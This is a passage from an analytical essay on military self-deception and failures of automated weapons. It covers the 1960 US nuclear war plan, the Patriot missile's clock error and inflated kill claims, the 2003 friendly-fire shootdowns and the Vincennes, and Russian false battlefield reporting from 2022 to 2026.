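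Censors have removed several of Kistiakowsky's conclusions from the memorandum. Burr uses other papers to show that Kistiakowsky questioned whether the damage rules led to overkill, and whether it made sense to aim five weapons at a Soviet military target in retaliation, since the bombers based there might already have left. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The record of the telephone call in which the aide repeated this has since gone missing from the Navy's archives. Eisenhower, who had about two months left in office, let the plan go ahead. Gates passed Kistiakowsky's report to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day he left the Pentagon.

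### What Kennedy heard

On 13 September 1961 General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed President John F. Kennedy on the plan. The briefing text, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, lists fourteen options, which differed in how long the forces had had to prepare. Under the first, 1,004 bombers and missiles would leave at once with 1,685 weapons. Under the last, after at least fourteen hours' preparation, 2,244 bombers and missiles would carry 3,267 weapons.

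Lemnitzer acknowledged that the plan was rigid. Kennedy could spare the countries of eastern Europe, apart from their air defences, and could order the forces to hold back a whole category of attacks, such as those on cities. But the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". The attack was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because later bombers depended on the first weapons to destroy air defences. Weapons held back might not survive for later use, and nobody could quickly rework the plan after the order to execute it. About 800 of the aim points were military, many of them near cities, so an attack on military targets alone would still kill many millions of people.

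By Kaplan's account, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had asked the previous December whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan".

Lemnitzer also told Kennedy that the effort against each target matched its worth and that the plan had eliminated unplanned duplication, claims that several commanders disputed. His text does not mention that the heads of the Army and Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific had called the damage rules excessive. He concluded that the plan should allow the United States to "prevail", although he expected some Soviet weapons to get through even if the United States struck first.

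Kennedy had already heard another briefing in July, on the consequences of nuclear war, and remarked afterwards, "And we call ourselves the human race" (National Security Archive, *After Briefing on Likely Death Tolls, JFK Remarked*, 2014). Six days after Lemnitzer's presentation, Kennedy's military adviser sent the general a list of questions about the plan, including whether an attack could leave out urban areas.

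The options changed slowly. An insider later described the next version of the plan, SIOP-63, as "five choices for massive retaliation". According to documents from the National Security Archive, the smallest of the five options in 1971 still used about 3,200 weapons, roughly as many as the whole 1961 plan. Burr dates the first fundamental change in the options to the late 1970s, after the Nixon and Carter administrations had pressed for limited options.

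### Blast without fire

The planners also underestimated the destruction and deaths each weapon would cause, because they calculated damage from blast and left out fire. Lynn Eden, a scholar of military organisations, reported this finding in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). A nuclear explosion gives off intense heat that can start many fires at once over a wide area, and these can merge into a single mass fire.

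The omission mattered more as weapons grew. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure rises with the cube root of the explosive power. In perfectly clear air, the distance at which heat reaches a given intensity rises with the square root. The planners' average weapon was 3.8 megatons, about 170 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Its blast would reach about five and a half times as far and, in such air, its heat would reach about thirteen times as far.

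The technical reply is that fire was hard to predict, and this was a serious difficulty in 1960. Haze and cloud weaken the heat from the explosion, and whether fires start and spread depends on the season, the buildings and what is inside them. Blast varies much less with these conditions, so engineers could calculate it with more confidence.

The argument that fire damage was too uncertain to predict became less persuasive from the late 1970s, when the physicist Harold Brode began arguing that simultaneous fires were a predictable effect of nuclear explosions. According to the National Security Archive's account of Lynn Eden's work, Brode and his colleagues spent part of the 1980s under a government contract developing a way to calculate mass fires for use in the war plan. Eden also examined a famous, photographed 1953 test in which the blast flattened a house. The testers had made the house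 highly fire-resistant, so the test could show little about fire. Some of the uncertainty about fire came from the government's choices about what to study.

Burke, Kistiakowsky and Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, all objected in 1960 and 1961 to counting blast damage but not fire. The same figures served both planners and presidents. A planner who must guarantee a target's destruction has some reason to ignore an effect he cannot rely on, because his figure is then a safe minimum. But a president deciding whether to attack needs to know what will probably happen, and counting fire damage as zero gives him a bad estimate.

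### The reviews of 1989 to 1991

Around 1989 Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Pentagon, began leading a review of the plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, published in April 1991, reported the results, citing unnamed sources. The plan then covered about 8,500 targets with some 12,000 weapons. The reviewers, a small team of senior civilians, proposed cutting well over 1,000 targets, perhaps more than 2,000. They found rules that put four or more weapons on one target, as well as targets of little value, such as unmanned alternative command posts and reserve airstrips.

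Not all of the cuts corrected old mistakes. About 1,000 of the targets were in eastern Europe, where the Soviet alliance had just collapsed. The Pentagon also expected a smaller budget and an arms treaty that would reduce its stock of weapons. The four-weapon rule and the empty airstrips are better evidence of error, because they were already wasteful before the Cold War ended. A former senior official told the newspaper that planners with so many weapons seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole".

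General Lee Butler, who had pushed for reform while on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, took over SAC in January 1991 and reviewed the plan himself. He described the review eight years later in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*. He had full access to the plan for the first time in thirty years, and found that it contained 12,500 targets and about 10,000 weapons. Different groups were responsible for different sections, and he doubted that anyone had ever examined every target. His staff were aghast when he said he would. He eventually cut the number of targets by 75 percent.

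Butler's totals differ from the newspaper's, perhaps because one source counted installations and the other counted aim points. The 75 percent figure is a poor measure of how wrong the old plan was, because Butler did not separate the targets he removed as mistakes from those that the end of the Cold War had made pointless. He was also campaigning against nuclear weapons by 1999. His account of the review itself is easier to trust, because he had told Congress in 1991 that he meant to check every target and weapon.

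### Complexity and secrecy

Military secrecy kept many civilians from learning what was in the plan. In 1960 its planners created a special category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to restrict access, and even civilian officials with the right clearance had trouble seeing the plan. A president's science adviser needed a special letter to get a three-day briefing. In 1962, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Lemnitzer told Kennedy that he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department, and an aide gave this as the reason certain information was missing from the president's emergency briefcase.

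Even officers with every clearance did not understand the plan, and secrecy does not explain why. The men who approved it in December 1960 had not studied it. Butler had commanded nuclear bombers without knowing the whole plan, and the staff who wrote it each knew only a section. The plan was so complex that even an accurate briefing could leave its audience unable to judge it.

The faults were fairly easy to find, though. York's rule can be stated in one sentence, Kistiakowsky found the main problems in three days, and McNamara found several in a single visit. Outsiders who gained access and asked about particular targets learned a good deal quickly, which suggests that secrecy did more than complexity to keep civilians ignorant. Correcting the faults thoroughly took Miller's team about two years.

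Ignorance also explains only part of what happened. Eisenhower understood by the end of November 1960 that the plan would destroy far more than he thought deterrence required, and McNamara had seen the effect of the damage rules by February 1961. Yet both left most of the plan in place. They faced an Air Force that wanted the plan, a Joint Staff that gave priority to striking Soviet nuclear forces, and intelligence analysts who kept finding more of those forces to strike. Thirty years later, Miller's reviewers still found targets with four or more weapons assigned.

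## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and 2003

Unlike the American nuclear plan, the Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile, was tested in war, against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In the first war, the Army misjudged how its crews were using the weapon, and then how often it had worked. By the second, the Army trusted the weapon's automatic mode too much.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In 1991 the Army put batteries in fixed positions around airfields, ports and cities and used them against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

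### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the Dhahran air base, did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The radar first searches its whole beam for anything that resembles a Scud. The computer then uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar looks only inside the range gate, a window around that point. If the object is there, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it, but if the range gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the Scud.

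The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where the digits of one tenth never end (0.000110011001100...), just as the digits of one third never end in decimals. The Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the rest. The computer scientist Robert Skeel calculated in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

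The clock therefore lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly a ten-millionth of a second, with each tick. In 100 hours it ticked 3.6 million times (100 × 3,600 × 10) and lost 0.34 seconds in total. A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour, the approximate speed GAO gives, covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists the error as 687 metres, which implies a speed of about two kilometres a second.

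| Hours since the computer was last restarted | Clock ticks | Error in seconds | Shift of the window in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Skeel noticed that this does not fully explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are 0.34 seconds short, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. But while adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, and they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full error remained.

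GAO's staff were able to confirm the inaccurate time calculation by reading the program, because programmers had written out its instructions. A machine-learning component would have had no such instructions to check.

### Who knew about the fault

Israeli crews had attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach that point after about 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials had not used the data to work this out.

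The office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours. Its crew could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

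The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents that put the software tape's arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. But a message giving a specific interval, such as "restart every eight hours", could have gone out without waiting for the tape, and would have been enough to protect the barracks from this fault. The Army failed to connect the engineers' knowledge that long running caused the error with the crew's knowledge of how long their battery had been on.

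### The claimed success rate

During the war, American leaders described the Patriot as nearly perfect. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once gave its record as 33 for 33, and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42. Official figures then fell from 100 percent to 96, 80, 70 and 52, according to *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, by the House Committee on Government Operations. The committee thought Bush and Schwarzkopf had probably not known the claims were false.

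| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzkopf | 33 of 33 | Scuds intercepted |
| Bush | 41 of 42 | Scuds intercepted |
| Army, 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Successful engagements |
| Army, April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scuds hit, though not necessarily destroyed |
| Army, April 1992 | 25% | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence |
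| GAO, September 1992 | 9% | Engagements with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead |

Part of the fall comes from a change in what people counted. A Patriot can hit a Scud but leave its warhead intact, and the warhead can still kill people when it lands.

The first figures came largely from the weapon itself. A Patriot of that period exploded near its target and sprayed it with fragments. If it exploded close to the target's calculated position, the computer recorded a "probable kill". The computer could not check whether the fragments had hit anything, and the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the Scud's warhead was likely to be destroyed. An explosion in the sky also looked like a success to the crews and to television viewers. The Scuds tended to break up as they came down, and the committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war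 had gone after debris or false targets.

After the war the Army relied on two main documents, and GAO found serious weaknesses in both. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which some crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. The officer who kept it said he had never meant it as an analysis. The other was a study of damage on the ground, which assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage the warhead had caused. One engineer did the fieldwork in Saudi Arabia in 24 days, and often reached a site after people had filled the crater and removed the debris. The small team that wrote the Army's assessment came from the Patriot Program Office, related Army offices and Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer.

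GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) then looked at the engagements in which the Army was most confident. It found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9 percent of engagements, or about four of the 47 Scuds engaged. It found weaker evidence for another 16 percent, the rest of the Army's 25 percent.

### Postol and his critics

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought even this was generous. He and his colleague George Lewis studied television footage of about half the engagements. They wrote in a letter, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, that they had found no convincing evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. Postol (1992) showed Congress a series of frames in which a Patriot seems to blow up a piece of a Scud's fuel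 tank while the warhead flies on and explodes on the ground about eleven seconds later. He told the committee that the Patriot had missed by hundreds of metres in all but two to four of roughly 25 attempts. Its fragments spread out as they flew, so a Patriot that missed by 30 metres was one-ninth as likely to damage its target as one that missed by 10 metres.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, replied that television footage was misleading. Successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a Scud at full speed travels 35 metres in that time, so a Patriot that exploded beside the warhead could appear to have exploded behind it. This is a good reason to distrust apparent misses of a few tens of metres, but it cannot by itself explain misses of hundreds. GAO (1992), which was asked to judge Postol's method, nevertheless found that the footage could not settle the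 question.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, instead based his case for the Patriot on the damage on the ground. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and he argued that the cities had suffered much less damage than so many warheads should have caused. However, many of the Scuds landed in the desert or the sea. Others broke up and arrived with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned, even though no Patriot had engaged them, so a dud warhead was poor evidence of an interception.

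The 9 percent figure measures how good the evidence was, and the Patriot's real success rate may have been higher. Nobody can now establish that rate, because the Army decided to do without recorders and so did not collect the necessary data. That decision had also made the clock fault harder to find. At the 1992 hearing General Jay Garner called the Patriot's performance a miracle, while the Army acknowledged that it had no scientific proof of success.

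### Automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only when a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer from the manufacturer told him the company had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to fight a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it can easily misidentify objects and where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

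The Scuds changed that, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a crew to take each step by hand. Hawley says that the Army was so pleased with the Patriot after the 1991 war that it grew complacent and relied too much on automatic mode. In 1992, the year GAO found strong evidence for only a few kills, he wrote a paper warning of trouble but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained its control officers for twelve years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

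### Three friendly fire incidents

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, killing no one. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

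After the loss of the Tornado, some commanders tried to prevent a second shootdown by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to be prepared, and had forgotten or did not know that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and shot it down. The case closely fits Perrow's warning that a safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest of a system.

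The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. This is far better evidence than the Army had in 1991. However, the Arms Control Association pointed out in *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* that the Army had not fully explained why the system failed to target several other Iraqi missiles.

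Patriot units had those nine missiles to shoot at, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board reckoned that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations. In two million observations, it would make two such mistakes on average. If it also engaged nine real missiles, two of its eleven engagements would be against friendly aircraft, as happened in 2003. An officer told that the system classified aircraft correctly 99.9999 percent of the time would reasonably trust it, even though nearly one in five of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft.

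The rarity of these incidents does not excuse every fault. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, and the board found that this equipment had performed "very poorly". It had also done badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. The software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and the Army had trained operators to trust the system. The board recommended giving operators more control.

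Hawley's investigation for the Army, which began in 2004, reached a similar conclusion. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), published in the Armed Forces Journal, he described the crews' reliance on the machine as automation bias. He did not mainly blame the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. He argued that an automated weapon supervised by a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. Hawley has an interest in showing that his 1992 warning was right, but the Army's board of inquiry was just as harsh, and criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

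There is no simple remedy, because a crew that checks every shot may be too slow to stop a large missile attack. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was not tested in that war. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement.

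### USS Vincennes

The opposite failure had already occurred at sea on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system could track aircraft and automate much of the firing process. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The official inquiry blamed human error, including stress.

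*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) argues that the 1988 and 2003 cases have something in common, which is missed if the 1988 crew is thought to have simply disregarded good information. That explanation suggests trusting the machine more after 1988 and less after 2003. Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude but did not display whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on paper, within the four minutes between the aircraft's appearance and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for showing the rate of change.

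The crew may also have checked the wrong aircraft because the airliner's track number had changed. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, the *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while another American ship had labelled it 4131. Aegis adopted the second number without alerting the crew, and 4474 was reassigned to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate data for that aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. Ding treats this as possible but unproven. Another explanation is that the crew misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

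The Navy had few ways to discover such problems beforehand. Ding cites a GAO report on Aegis published three weeks after the disaster but based on earlier interviews. Aircraft in the tests came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell from other movements when a test was about to start. They could therefore guess the direction, timing and type of the threat. Good test results did not show that a crew could identify an unexpected aircraft in four minutes.

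### Operators or software

Ding thinks the main cause of such accidents is often how the Pentagon bought the software years earlier. In its usual "waterfall" method, officials write down all the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the crews who will operate it get a real say only in the final tests. Nobody has asked them before then how they will use it. By that stage, changing the design is slow and expensive, so confusing displays are hard to replace and known faults stay. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a specification for Aegis, and the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours.

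Ding contrasts this argument with two older ones. Perrow attributes accidents to complexity and tight coupling. A rival school holds that organisations such as aircraft carrier crews can run dangerous systems safely through experience and a culture of learning from mistakes. Both focus more on the armed forces that operate a system than on the contractors that build it. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* has the same emphasis, referring to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioning RCA.

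Ding's evidence is strongest where a known fault went uncorrected. Testers had found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor told its operators about it in training, and the same error later killed the Tornado's crew. The F/A-18 fits his argument less well, and he accepts that the false track was hard to foresee. He also describes how a different method seems to have worked during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its programs in short cycles with their users, repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours. However, this was a single operation, and a faulty planning tool cannot fire on friendly aircraft. All of Ding's cases are American, and the three he uses as his main test are accidents, so they cannot show how often waterfall software works safely.

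Dhahran does not fully fit his argument either. He attributes the failure to the distance between contractors and crews, which is fair, since nobody had asked how long the batteries ran. But Skeel's account traces the software error to rapid changes programmers made to old software to meet an urgent need. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Working in short cycles with users might have revealed the long running times sooner, but it would not by itself have ensured that programmers inserted the new routine everywhere.

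Hawley also criticises the waterfall, but he emphasises training more than Ding does. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much in 2003, because they had so little time and information. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases over several years, and complains that the Army moves people to other jobs before they become expert. He reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 were still occurring in operational tests of the Patriot, especially when events departed from the script.

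## Russia in 2022 and Israel in 2023

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it expected to take Kyiv within three days. Within six weeks its army had retreated from the city's outskirts. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through Israel's new $1.1 billion border barrier in more than a hundred places. Both governments had overrated their own forces. Fear and secrecy explain much of Russia's mistake, while Israel's came largely from trust in equipment.

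### What Moscow expected

The fullest early account of the Russian plan is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London. It draws on captured Russian orders and data from the Ukrainian general staff. Two of the four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and they call their work testimony rather than scholarship. The captured orders are good evidence of what Russia's planners expected, but there is much less evidence of what generals told President Vladimir Putin in private.

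Under the plan, missiles and aircraft would first destroy Ukraine's air defences. Columns would then drive to the main cities by road, bypassing resistance, while the special services killed or captured the country's leaders. By the tenth day the army would be clearing up scattered Ukrainian units, and by August Russia would be ready to annex the country. The planners thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops.

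This confidence came partly from surveys by the Federal Security Service (FSB), which described Ukrainians as apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. RUSI's *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* points out that the FSB treated people's dislike of their government in peacetime as a guide to how they would behave under attack. While the FSB misjudged the enemy, the military leadership, above all General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, misjudged Russia's own forces. Gerasimov told foreign officials that he commanded "the second most powerful Army in the world", and told the British that Russia had matched the United States in conventional strength. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, his assurances did much to persuade the special services that their plan would work.

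### What the army could do

Russia invaded with 136 battalion tactical groups. A brigade or regiment formed each group for a particular operation by pooling its professional soldiers and adding tanks and artillery. About half the men, and the commanders, had barely met before. The groups also varied widely in size. In late April 2022, two groups were fighting near each other in eastern Ukraine, one with about 400 men and six tanks, the other with about 800 men and fourteen tanks. Higher headquarters seem to have treated all groups as interchangeable. The 136 groups would have totaled about 54,000 men if all had been the size of the smaller one, and about 109,000 if all had been the size of the larger. Two months of fighting may have shrunk the smaller group, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues attribute the differences to the equipment each parent unit could supply.

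Ukrainians estimated that Russia's air force began the war with fewer than 100 fully trained pilots in current practice. They found protective covers still on the sensors of some aircraft they had shot down. The cruiser *Moskva*'s radar was supposed to guide the Black Sea Fleet's air defence, but there was no sign that it was switched on when Ukrainian missiles hit the ship in April 2022. The weapons mostly worked, but crew training and routine maintenance were weak.

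Most Russian ground units got their orders a day or less before they crossed the border. They set off short of fuel, food and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers arrived in Ukrainian towns with unloaded weapons. Units had too little time to exchange encryption keys for their radios, and some took mobile phones from local people, so the Ukrainians could listen in. During March, only 10 to 20 percent of the radio traffic between brigades and battalion groups dealt with directing the fighting, and most of the rest was about where units were. Columns crowded onto the same roads and blocked the junctions. A week into the war, the army had to reorganise its supply system for a longer campaign. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also blames poor planning, supply problems and low combat readiness.

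Zabrodskyi and colleagues think the plan could still have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently. North of Kyiv the Russians outnumbered the defenders twelve to one, and in the south they took Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting. At Mariupol, where they had prepared for fierce resistance, they adapted quickly and eventually took the city. Gerasimov's army was powerful, but he wrongly believed it could carry out this plan at a day's notice.

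### Why nobody corrected the plan

A very small group wrote the plan, and even deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned only days beforehand that Russia would invade and occupy Ukraine. Secrecy around the American nuclear plan of 1960 mainly kept out civilians, but in Moscow it also kept out the officers who could have said how much fuel a division needed or how many roads it would take to move one. The army attacked in too many directions with too few troops, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues infer from this that the specialists who contributed technical judgements did not know what the judgements were for. They found no sign of a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan from the enemy's point of view. The plan also had no fallback if speed failed, which they consider more damaging than the FSB's mistake about Ukrainian opinion.

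The same secrecy helped Russia to surprise Ukraine, which had few troops on the northern route to Kyiv. A general staff that wants surprise has to leave some of its own troops uninformed, and the invasion surprised many Russian soldiers too.

False reporting is harder to trace. The commander of a newly formed battalion group had to rely on what the parent units told him about the men and vehicles they had sent. Officers who failed tended to be replaced or threatened by their superiors, so they had reason to hide problems or blame somebody else. There is more direct evidence of false reporting by intelligence officers. The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes a later RUSI study, which found that Russian intelligence officers habitually exaggerated their successes. They had told their superiors that their network of agents in Ukraine would actively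 support an invasion.

On 30 March 2022 the White House, citing declassified intelligence, said that Putin's advisers, afraid to tell him the truth, were misinforming him about how badly the army was doing. This statement is consistent with what RUSI found, but the United States was arming Ukraine and did not publish the underlying intelligence. The statement concerns reports made after the invasion began, so it does not show what Putin had been told about the army's readiness when he decided to attack.

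Most of the failures that Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe in the first days happened because units learned of the war only the day before, and a unit with so little notice will run short even if nobody has stolen anything. Popular accounts also blame corruption. Theft can produce false reports, since an officer who sells fuel must still record it as present, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues reject the picture of an "irredeemably corrupt" army with unreliable weapons.

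Honest reports might not have been enough either, because an officer who expects no resistance can truthfully report that his unit is ready. *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia's Bungled Invasion* suggests that much of the Russian military shared the same mistaken ideas about modern war. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *British analysts explain why Russian secret services failed in plans to occupy* (2023), the planners expected to repeat the 2014 seizure of Crimea, when Ukraine's forces did not fight back.

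Once the war began, the Russians also misjudged the effect of their own strikes. In the first 48 hours they attacked about 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air defence sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones. Officers assumed that a strike had succeeded unless they had direct evidence that it had not, much as the Patriot's computer had recorded "probable kills" in 1991. The air force believed the defences were gone and sent aircraft out without their jamming equipment. The Ukrainians learned to exploit this assumption by photographing bombed hangars, printing the pictures on large sheets, and using them to hide aircraft at bases the Russians had marked as destroyed.

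### False reports in 2025 and 2026

Four years into the war, Russian commanders were still reporting victories that had not happened. Much of the evidence comes from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that compares Russian claims with published footage and other evidence from the front. In October 2025, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Gerasimov told Putin that his troops had surrounded up to 5,500 Ukrainian soldiers near Pokrovsk and another 18 battalions at Kupiansk. ISW found no evidence for either claim. The January 2026 figures in the table come from Interia's *Mówił o setkach ukraińskich żołnierzy. Punktują człowieka Putina*, and the October 2026 figures come from Kurir's *GENERALI LAGALI PUTINA, A ON SADA OBMANJUJE AMERIKANCE!* (2026).

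| Date of the claim | Claim | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Russia holds 70% of Vovchansk | 23% |
| January 2026 | Over 500 sq km taken since the start of the year | 265 sq km |
| October 2026 | About 6,500 sq km taken since the start of the year | Net gain of about 144.5 sq km, January to September |
| October 2026 | Over 1,800 sq km taken since September | Net loss of about 122 sq km |

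The size of the gap in the third row depends on the counting method, because a net figure subtracts the ground Ukraine retook, while Putin counted only captures. The Daily Beast's *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing* puts his total at five times what the map project DeepState showed, which would make the true figure about 1,300 square kilometres. It also puts his total 45 percent above other monitors' figures, which may be a mistake for 45 times. At the same briefing Gerasimov announced the capture of Kupiansk, which he had already announced nearly a year earlier.

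Pro-war Russian bloggers, some of whom raise money for the troops, mock such statements as "beautiful reports". One of them, Yuri Kotenok, wrote in November 2026 that commanders present a small raid or a scouting party as the capture of a village to help their careers, and that the exaggeration grows at each level of command. Mondo's *Putina komandanti lažu o uspjesima u Ukrajini*, citing Sky News, describes commanders using AI to fake footage of soldiers raising Russian flags in villages they had not taken.

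It is less clear whether Putin believes any of this. A televised briefing is partly a performance, and Dagens' *Parallel reality* (2026) gives two competing explanations: Gerasimov is deceiving Putin to keep his job, or both men want to convince Western governments that Ukraine is bound to lose. Denis Popovich, a Ukrainian commentator quoted by OBOZ.UA, thinks Putin believes the figures and that Gerasimov may too. ISW thinks the Kremlin uses the claims to pressure the West, and that senior officers probably have a false picture of the front.

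In January 2026, Atesh, a partisan group that works against the Russian army, said that officers of the 122nd Motor Rifle Regiment had falsely reported taking positions around Kupiansk. According to the group, headquarters then marked the area as secure on its maps and forbade the artillery to fire there, so the gunners refused when Russian infantry pinned down in the area asked for support. If the account is true, it would help to show that such false claims were not meant only for foreign governments, since a lie meant only for them would not need to appear on the gunners' maps. But the story, which 24sata's *Rusi zbog vlastite laži upali u smrtonosnu zamku u Ukrajini* repeats, rests on Atesh's own unnamed agents.

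### Saddam Hussein in 2003

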